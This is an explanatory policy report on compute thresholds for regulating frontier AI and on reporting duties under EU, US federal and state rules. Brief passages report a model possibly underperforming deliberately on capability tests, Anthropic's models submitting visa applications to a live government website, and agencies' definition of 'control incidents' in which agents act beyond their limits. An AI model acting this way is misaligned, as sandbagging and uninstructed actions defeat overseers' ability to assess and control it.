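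A hypothetical model shows how the choice of counting rules can determine whether a model exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Amounts are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold is 10.

| Computing | Amount | Heim and Koessler | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, with the model's attempts | 1.0 | No | Yes | Yes |
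| Generating private synthetic data | 1.0 | No | No | Yes |
| Failed experiments | 5.0 | No | No | No |
| **Total that counts** | | **8.5** | **9.6** | **10.6** |

This model is above the threshold only under the Commission's rules. Erben and colleagues would let the developer skip detailed tracking of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, because together they make up less than 20% of the total.

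The Commission's rules also have a gap for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The developer does not have to count the computing that trained the larger model, so the small model's total may exclude the work that produced most of its ability.

### Changing a finished model

The Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after the main pre-training run starts, including updates after release, as work on the same model. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP by release would therefore cross the EU threshold once its developer used more than another 10^24 FLOP to improve it.

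A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models in the EU's systemic-risk class and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others.

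For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold for a new model. DeepSeek's post-training of R1 used about a quarter as much compute as its pre-training, so an outside company could have made a change of that size to someone else's model without becoming its provider. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would instead have treated a model as new if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A fixed limit is easier to apply when the original model's training compute is secret, but developers of smaller models would almost never reach it.

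### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The American figure came first, in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As of July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model that large, so the threshold was a way to cover the next generation of models. The order also set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether this lower threshold made sense, because there was little research on scaling laws in biology and many more organisations could afford such runs. President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

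The EU set its threshold at 10^25 in the AI Act, adopted in June 2024. Erben and colleagues think legislators probably wanted to include the most advanced models of the time. One model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially passed 10^25 by July 2024, and outside estimates put a few others above it, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Llama 3.1 405B falls between the two thresholds.

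These origins explain the rough size of the numbers but not their exact values. Nothing in particular happens to a model at 10^25 FLOP. A run 1% below the line and another 1% above it differ by about 2% in compute, which would mean a 0.1% difference in loss under the illustrative scaling law above. The Commission's margin of error is 15 times the 2% gap in compute. The thresholds are powers of ten, which are easy to remember and to write into law. The tenfold difference between the American and European figures equals about a year and a half of growth, because the training compute of notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year.

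The Commission uses a third figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all, and has explained this choice in more detail. It bases the figure on eight models with roughly a billion parameters, whose training compute ranges from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. One with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold, while one with 600 million is above it because its developer used far more data. The draft had proposed 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by another law firm, Orrick. The Commission raised the figure tenfold after deciding that some of its original examples, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, were not the kind of model the Act was meant for. That was a reasonable decision about whom to regulate, but it does not show when models become general-purpose.

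Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's main threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their forecasts of how many models would have passed 10^25 by various dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. That range was too wide to estimate how much work the existing threshold would create for the AI Office.

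A somewhat arbitrary threshold is acceptable if crossing it only leads to a closer look. The EU already uses such a threshold for online platforms, which must assess their systemic risks once they reach 45 million monthly users in the Union. The AI Act also allows mistakes to be corrected. A developer above 10^25 can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. A number that legislators chose partly because it was round becomes harder to defend the more a law demands of developers as soon as they cross it.

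## Where training compute misleads, and what could replace it

Developers get more capability from the same number of FLOP every year, because they find better model designs, cleaner data and more efficient training methods. A fixed compute threshold therefore corresponds to a higher level of capability over time.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

The compute needed to reach a fixed capability is estimated to fall by a factor of between about three and about six each year. This compounds, so after three years the requirement is 27 times smaller on the lower estimate (3 × 3 × 3) and 216 times smaller on the higher one. The table follows a capability that initially takes 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the 2023 US executive order.

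| Years later | FLOP needed if it falls 3-fold a year | FLOP needed if it falls 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The compute needed to reach the capability drops below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 2.1 years on the lower estimate and 1.3 years on the higher. Chips are also getting cheaper. If both trends held, matching a run that cost $126 million in 2024 would cost about $1.7 million in 2027 on the lower estimate and about $220,000 on the higher. A university department could afford that, and its model would be below both thresholds.

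These rates are rough. Heim and Koessler note that only a few papers have measured efficiency gains, and that researchers disagree about which kind of performance to hold constant and when to test for it. Loss gives a smoother trend, but a benchmark is closer to what people care about. The two estimates differ by a factor of two after one year and a factor of eight after three, so a law that adjusted automatically at either rate could soon be badly wrong.

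Some companies correct for efficiency with effective compute, the compute that older methods would have needed to match a model's performance. They use it to decide when a model is due for safety tests. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now, because outsiders would need access to the model and to proprietary information to check it.

It is unclear whether to raise or lower the threshold. Lowering it at the rate efficiency improves would keep it tied to the same capability, but would cover more start-ups and academics every year. Heim and Koessler think it should fall no faster than that, since society may also get better at coping with a given capability. For example, a model that finds software flaws is less dangerous once defenders have used a similar one to fix them.

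### Models that come out in the wrong order

Efficiency matters less if officials only want to know which of this year's models is the most advanced, but ranking even those models by training compute may put them in the wrong order. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, argued that the frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, which was a good rule at the time. In 2025, however, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and then the more capable GPT-5, which Epoch AI judged had probably used less training compute.

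Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's mathematics or programming with far fewer FLOP than pre-training used. Regulators who count only pre-training compute miss this improvement altogether. They could add the compute from both stages, but the total would combine quantities that affect capability differently.

Officials also lose some ability to forecast. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that reliance on pre-training made the field relatively transparent and predictable, because regulators could see who was gathering chips and energy and could use scaling laws to estimate what advance to expect. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use pre-training compute as their example of how a proxy can go wrong, though they still think it is important.

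The GPT-5 case is weaker evidence against using compute to decide which models to examine. GPT-4 was probably already above 10^25 FLOP, so both later models very likely were too. Compute was misleading for ranking two models near the top, but it would still have separated both from thousands of much smaller ones.

### Computing spent after training

Running a finished model is called inference. A model often gives better answers if it reasons for longer, or if it makes many attempts and some procedure picks the best. Neither adds to its training compute.

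Llama 3.1 405B uses about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token it generates, or two operations per parameter. A thousand attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, would take about 8 × 10^18 FLOP. That is less than a millionth of the model's training compute and would cost about $10 at the 2024 chip price and 40% utilisation.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra inference could make a model below a training-compute threshold as powerful as one above it. Gains tend to level off until researchers find new ways to use the extra computing, so a model at GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. But the paper also reproduces a result in which performance had not levelled off after a 10,000-fold increase. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) uses illustrative figures to suggest that a capability needing 10^26 training FLOP might need only 10^24 with enough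 inference. Ansari also compared the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary approach, and found that none attached any duty to inference compute.

Adding inference compute to the training total would not work well, because the same model could be above the threshold for a customer who asks for a thousand attempts and below it for one who asks for a single attempt. Counting every customer's use would mostly measure the model's popularity. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold for pre-training and adding a lower training threshold for systems that rely heavily on inference, though a regulator would have to define how much reliance counts as heavy.

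Training compute still matters here. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, a response to California's frontier policy report, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) at the Institute for Law & AI note that when two models get the same amount of inference, the one with more training compute tends to do better.

### Small models with large abilities

Distillation can transfer abilities from a model that took an enormous training run to one trained with far less compute than the threshold. Officials who have already examined the large model should be less surprised by the small one. A threshold can therefore still give warning of abilities that will later spread, but distillation may make that warning much shorter than the one to two years in the efficiency table.

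Specialised models are harder to deal with, because there may be no large model to serve as a warning. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says compute correlates strongly with capability "for a given type of AI model". Biological design tools, such as programs that predict protein structures, are a different type from chatbots. Heim and Koessler say these tools generally need about 100 times less training compute, and that data quality matters much more for them.

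The American order's lower threshold for biological models shows how hard it is to choose a number for them. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, reports that one model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. The threshold also left out models that had biological abilities but were trained mostly on other kinds of data.

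### Hooker's critique

Biology is one part of Hooker's case against compute thresholds in general. She calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She led a research group at Cohere, an AI developer with a commercial interest in how such rules turn out, and Cohere's policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, draws on her essay. But much of her evidence is public, so anyone can check it.

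She points to small models that beat large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best scores from models of 13 billion parameters or fewer rose in two years from an average of about 39% to about 77%. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because they compare models by size, while the thresholds are in FLOP. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 22 times as much text as a 176-billion-parameter model uses the same amount of training compute. Some of the small models' progress therefore probably came from more training compute.

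Her argument about prediction is stronger. To justify a particular threshold, someone would have to say which dangers begin at about that level. But scaling laws describe loss rather than particular abilities, and they are often fitted to fewer than 100 models. Performance at writing code has followed a fairly predictable curve over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have changed erratically.

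She also objects that FLOP measure the computation used to train a model, not how people have secured or deployed it. Two models with the same training compute fall in the same class even if only one has had safety training. A company can also connect several modest models, or give one a search tool, and get a system much more capable than any single model's FLOP count suggests.

### The first-filter reply

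Heim and Koessler accept much of this but reply that a first filter should trigger only cheap or temporary duties, such as notifying the government, testing the model and protecting it from theft in the meantime. Closer tests should then determine which expensive duties apply. If those tests show the model is harmless, the company should be able to drop the precautions.

An example with invented numbers shows what such a filter gains and loses. Suppose companies release 1,000 models in a year, of which 10 are dangerous, and officials have a test that detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Testing every model would find 8 dangerous models and wrongly flag 99 harmless ones, on average. Suppose instead that officials test only the 50 models above a compute threshold, and these include 8 of the 10 dangerous ones. They would find 6.4 dangerous models on average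 and wrongly flag about 4 harmless ones. The filter would therefore find 1.6 fewer dangerous models, but avoid 950 tests and about 95 false alarms.

That is a good trade-off if officials can run only 50 tests. But if distillation and efficiency gains left only 3 of the 10 dangerous models above the threshold, even a perfect test of those models would find at most 3. Treating the threshold as a first filter therefore helps with harmless models above it but does hardly anything about dangerous models below it.

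Nobody knows how many models have abilities that their training compute fails to indicate. In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected improvements after pre-training to raise models' abilities without moving small models several generations ahead, partly because some of the techniques work better on large models. GPT-5 shows that compute doesn't strictly rank models by ability, but it doesn't contradict Heim and Koessler's claim. Specialised biological models are the clearest exception.

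### Fixed thresholds and moving ones

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends compute thresholds by arguing that they burden very few companies, since hardly any can carry out a frontier training run and those that can manage only one or two a year. That is true of the largest runs of the day, but as those runs grow, a fixed threshold soon covers smaller ones too. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with the number added each year rising. By then officials may have too many models to examine properly.

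Heim and Koessler describe two alternatives, which are to tie the threshold to the largest run so far or to a tenth of it. Either should keep the regulator's workload steadier, but the threshold would no longer correspond to a particular level of capability. Suppose the largest run is 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is a tenth of that, and the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year. After three years, the threshold will be about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, while matching the original leading model will take only 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP on the lower efficiency estimate, about 250 times less. A fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would be less than three times the compute needed to match that model.

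The choice between a moving and a fixed threshold depends on what officials are worried about. A moving threshold suits a search for unprecedented abilities, which are most likely to appear first in the biggest runs. It works poorly for tracking a known danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, because models with that ability would fall below the threshold just as more people became able to train them. A fixed threshold tracks the known danger for longer, but officials would have many more models to check. Heim and Koessler mention setting the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year, that margin would last about two years.

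Hooker would drop the single compute threshold and examine the top 5–10% of models each year, ranked on an index of several measures. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is set at 60% of median income, so it rises and falls with incomes. However, a regulator can find the top 5% only if it has data on the other 95%, so many small developers would have to report. The regulator would also examine the same share of models every year, regardless of how many were dangerous.

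### Other triggers

Bommasani and colleagues suggest choosing a measure that fits the purpose of the rule. They ask three questions about it: when its value becomes known, how easily people can agree on that value, and whether outsiders can check it. Timing limits what a law can require, because a developer can't follow special rules for handling training data if it learns only after releasing the model that they apply. Outside checks matter too. Under an earlier AI policy in New York, companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and widespread non-compliance followed. Weil and colleagues would also ask how closely the measure tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clear it is and how easily it adapts.

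No single measure does well on all of these.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | When it is known | Cost to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The largest runs | Efficient, distilled and specialised models; heavy inference | Before training | Low |
| AI research spending | Well-funded developers, including their unreleased models | Small developers with cheap methods | From budgets or annual accounts | Low to moderate |
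| Company revenue | Commercially successful developers | Developers with powerful models but few sales | After sales begin | Very low |
| Capability tests | Dangerous abilities, however the model acquired them | Abilities that testers fail to find | Once there is a model to test | High |
| Number of users | Models on which many people depend | Internal use, theft, misuse by a few people | After release | Low for online services, high for downloadable models |

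Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as companies. A law could identify these companies by their spending on AI research, which avoids several problems with using FLOP. Research spending includes the cost of reinforcement learning, of large models used to train small ones, and of models the company never releases, so the law would still cover a company that moved its computing between stages of development.

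Bommasani and colleagues are wary of ordinary measures of company size. OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by number of employees, while a huge company in another industry would qualify even if it were only trying out AI. Counting only spending on AI research solves much of the problem with large companies, though accountants would have to decide what belongs in that category. It doesn't help with small developers, and in one way it becomes outdated faster than a compute threshold, because efficiency gains reduce both the money and the FLOP needed for a given capability, while cheaper chips reduce only the money.

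Revenue is easier to check because it appears in audited accounts, but a company could have a dangerous model in its own data centre before it had sold anything.

Capability tests come closest to measuring what officials want to know, and they work equally well whether an ability came from pre-training, reinforcement learning or imitation. But failing to find an ability doesn't prove it is absent. Small changes in a test's wording can alter the results, and a company or even a model might deliberately underperform. Good tests also take a lot of work, so somebody still has to choose which models to test.

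Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by relative capability, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. They acknowledge that this definition could work poorly if progress slowed. Last year's best scores would then be close to this year's, so very few systems would qualify, at least until other developers caught up. The definition also excludes specialised systems that do badly on general tests but are dangerous in one field.

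The number of users is a good guide to how many people a failure would affect. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users there. But developers of downloadable models often cannot count their users, and companies that can count them disclose little. Bommasani and colleagues note that in a 2024 index of transparency at 14 major developers, the average score for information on effects after release was 15%, the lowest of any area. They suggest collecting figures from the services that host models instead.

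### Combining them

A law that combines several measures can cover models that pass any one threshold, or only models that pass all of them. Adding a threshold widens the law's coverage in the first case and narrows it in the second. Brundage and colleagues favour the first approach for specialised dangers, with a threshold for general capability and others for particular fields such as biology. A legislator who mainly wants to spare start-ups would choose the second, for example by requiring both a large training run and a large research budget, but that would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

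Screening models by training compute and then testing their capabilities has the most support. Heim and Koessler recommend it, and so do Weil and colleagues. Bommasani and colleagues are more reserved about compute. They say regulators should never use it alone and that, if they use it at all, it works best as a first screen that takes little effort. Hooker would still accept it as one measure in an index. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how to handle models below the compute threshold, where regulators seem to need another way to identify risky ones. The AI Act provides one by letting a scientific panel alert the Commission to a risky model that falls below every numerical threshold.

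Any combination a legislature chooses will need to be revised. Weil and colleagues call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, and note that the final draft of California's SB 1047 provided for no updates except an adjustment for inflation. They suggest regular reviews by a named, competent body, and a clause stating the law's purpose so that officials can't stretch it to cover ordinary chatbots. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have CAISI write a definition based on dangerous capabilities that changes as models change.

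## What governments have required developers to report

In October 2023, the US government became the first to require reports from developers who crossed a compute threshold. The EU and three American states have since passed their own laws, while the federal government has replaced compulsory reports with voluntary testing.

### The 2023 order and the quarterly rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. Companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to give the Commerce Department information about them, including safety test results. The administration began to apply this requirement in late January 2024, three months after Biden signed the order. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reports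 that the companies had committed to certain categories of test but did not yet have to follow a common standard, which NIST was still to write. Without that standard, Commerce could not easily compare companies' results.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed a regular schedule. A law firm's summary, Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), gives the details. The rule would have covered developers of models above 10^26 operations. It would also have covered companies with computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, if the machines were connected at 300 gigabits per second or faster. The networking condition leaves out data centres whose machines exchange data too slowly to train one large model together. Reporting would have worked like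 this:

1. Every quarter, the company tells BIS about any such model or cluster in its plans for the next six months.
2. BIS sends questions about the work, about how the company protects the training process and the model's parameters, and about red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.
3. The company has 30 days to answer.
4. If BIS asks anything further, the company has seven days.

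The two thresholds fit together fairly well. A cluster at the second threshold could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a month, so the cluster reports would have shown officials who could train such a model that quickly. Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 had only about a sixth of the speed needed to reach the cluster threshold, so only the model threshold would have covered a run on it. Whether a cluster reaches the threshold also depends on the number format. It takes about 101,000 H100 chips when counting 16-bit operations, so xAI's cluster of 100,000 would have fallen just short, though it would have been far above the threshold when counting 8-bit operations.

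The schedule is less convincing. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer knows only one to three weeks before the main run that its model will cross a threshold. A six-month forecast would therefore probably have contained many plans that later changed. It could also have missed runs altogether, because a developer that decided on a two-month run just after filing could have finished it before the next report was due. BIS seems to have had doubts too, since it asked for comments on whether quarterly reports were frequent enough. It also asked how to store sensitive data and whether to change the thresholds.

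Comments closed on 11 October 2024, less than a month before the presidential election. BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then, the original reporting duty had been in effect for just under a year.

### The EU's notification duty

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. If developers learn this one to three weeks before the main training run, the deadline falls between one week before the run starts and one week after. The Commission gets much less notice than BIS would have had, but the information is more reliable because the company has by then committed chips to the run.

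Notification puts the model in the Act's systemic-risk class unless the developer persuades the Commission otherwise. Developers of models in this class must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise breaches until 2 August 2026. Its powers now include fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

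### California, New York and Illinois

The compulsory American rules now come from the states. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, publish a transparency report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must also send that office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, so the law covers some models before release.

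SB 53 is much narrower than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists what legislators dropped, including annual independent audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and some disclosure of testing. They also lowered the maximum fines, which SB 53 caps at $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the computing cost for a first violation, or $12.6 million for the $126 million training run of 2024, and up to 30% for later ones.

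Within a year, other states had adopted some of what California dropped. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The act still has a 72-hour reporting deadline. It addresses catastrophic risk, which Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes as a foreseeable risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which excludes few, if any, leading commercial models.

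New York has also set up a registration portal, which developers with revenue above $500 million must use by 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect. A new state office, DIGIT, will run the scheme. Developers register as companies, whereas Hadfield and colleagues wanted a register of models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state says it can act against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson would not explain how.

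Illinois brought back the audit requirement when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, notes that no other American jurisdiction requires AI companies to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. The law's other duties resemble those in the California and New York laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must publish a framework covering ten topics, file transparency reports before deploying new or modified models, and give the state an annual statement of their ownership.

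| State | Signed | Duties begin | Deadline for reporting incidents | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | September 2025 | January 2026 | 15 days | No |
| New York (RAISE Act) | December 2025 | January 2027 | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois (SB 315) | July 2026 | 2027 or 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, from 2028 |

Davis Wright Tremaine says the Illinois law's main duties start on 1 January 2028, while The Paypers says the law takes effect at the start of 2027. Both could be right if the main duties start a year after the law takes effect.

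The difference between 15 days and 72 hours may matter less than it appears. A shorter deadline informs officials sooner, but gives the company less time to work out what happened. Both deadlines start only when the company learns of the incident, so even a 72-hour deadline doesn't help much if nobody notices for weeks. Anthropic's models submitted 20 visa applications to a live government website between May and August 2026, and the company disclosed this in October. The definition of an incident matters even more. If IFP is right that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack, no deadline would have helped in that case.

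California has not yet settled which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be or how officials should sort the incident reports they receive (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). The other two states will face the same questions. On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards and ways to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

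This kind of law has some support on the right. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. But when Utah considered a similar bill, with the same 10^26 threshold and a 15-day deadline, the Trump White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but did not pass the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

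### Executive Order 14409 and its secret threshold

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which covers models based on what they can do in a cyberattack, regardless of how much computing was used to train them. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how well a model must do on the tests to count as a "covered frontier model".

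A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that these provisions do not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

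This order does not require anyone to report a training run. Officials learn about a model when its developer approaches them, and they can test it only once a version exists. But they can examine the model itself, which the 2023 order did not offer, and they can identify dangerous cyber capabilities in a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the 2023 order's reporting threshold.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, set out the security case for early access in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Agencies can probe a model for offensive and defensive uses before its public release, so they may find vulnerabilities and likely forms of abuse sooner. The order treats advanced models much as governments treat sensors, lasers and avionics, which also have civilian and military uses. There is also a fairly good reason to classify the tests,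 since publishing them would show attackers which skills the government considers most dangerous and would let developers train their models to do well or badly on them.

The same analysis lists several ways the scheme could fail. Major developers could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days could be too short to find the risks. The order provided no new funding, and agencies would be storing sensitive details about the models, which would attract attackers.

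In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay classified, but objects to the White House's stated plan to keep the whole framework secret. Export controls have long been partly public. The government published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds at which products needed a licence, so companies knew when they needed one, but kept its assessment methods classified. She would like the government to publish the categories of capability that trigger a model review, and perhaps a compute screen, so that a developer could predict before a training run ends whether officials would want to see the model.

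She also wants a firm time limit on reviews, after which release is the default, as well as written reasons for each decision and a right of appeal. The order gives 30 days but doesn't specify when that period starts or what happens when it ends. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a two-week restricted release while officials were working informally, and about 100 organisations had early access to models under unpublished criteria.

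De Mooy has the stronger argument, because most of what she asks for would reveal nothing about the tests. Annual figures for how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided would be of little use to an attacker. Without them, Congress cannot tell whether the scheme is working or whether anyone is using it. A secret threshold also weakens a voluntary scheme, because a reluctant developer can avoid asking whether its model is covered and then say it didn't know. A public threshold would at least let everyone see which companies should have come forward.

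### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Trump called "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by company boards. Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

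Officials met representatives of the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI) on 3 December to agree deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), by 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for checking that its models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also "aim" to have had an independent board committee review their compliance.

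These steps should produce a lot of information inside the companies, but none of the December milestones is a report to the government. Officials will learn the auditors' findings only if a company chooses to share them or another rule requires it to.

Incident reporting is the job of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Trump set up on 4 October. After the visa applications came to light, it said developers must disclose such incidents immediately. Its leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But no statute yet backs this demand, and the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. It assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, to design a system for developers to warn the government of breaches,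 hacks and jailbreaks. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, thinks the demand for disclosure may prove more consequential than the visa applications themselves.

That could change. According to MeriTalk (2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, cited the visa case on 17 October as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting. Stan counts the 120 days from the 15 October meeting, which would make the recommendations due around 12 February 2027.

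The new system will need a definition of an incident, and three agencies have already written one. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for developers that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* quotes their definition of a control incident, in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set. Moving money or contacting outsiders without permission would count. An event that comes close to being a control incident is a near-miss. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is harmed, a control incident is caused by the AI system.

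The definition excludes actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking, because the agencies treat those as instructed. This makes sense for studying whether agents stay within their instructions, but it is too narrow for Michael's system, which is also supposed to cover jailbreaks and hacks. A company dealing with an incident also may not know for some time whether an attacker was involved, so a reporting duty would work better if the company could report the incident before classifying it.

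### What federal law requires now, and the bills in Congress

No general federal law requires a developer to report dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, as CNA explained in September 2026, though other rules apply in particular cases. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, so this rule may soon apply to it. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that conceals known dangers while claiming its product is safe, and every state has a law on breaches of personal data. A company that sees something alarming in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data has leaked and investors and consumers are unaffected.

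Two of the bills before Congress would change this. One of them, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would set the seven-day deadline for reports to the Commerce Department. It would also require the department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident, which would make the report less likely to go unread.

The FRONTIER Act is broader. It covers developers training models above 10^26 operations, the threshold Trump revoked in 2025. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, published an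 outline of a new version that would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal one. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that the new version would also add more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits for companies whose AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. No earlier American measure described here would require that disclosure or those audits. The full text is not public yet.

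Disagreement over whether federal law should override state law has delayed these bills more than the reporting duties have. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had earlier circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On a Washington panel covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind the Utah bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers of CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, replied that industry cares about having a single consistent standard in all 50 states, which would also spare small companies the cost of following many different rules.

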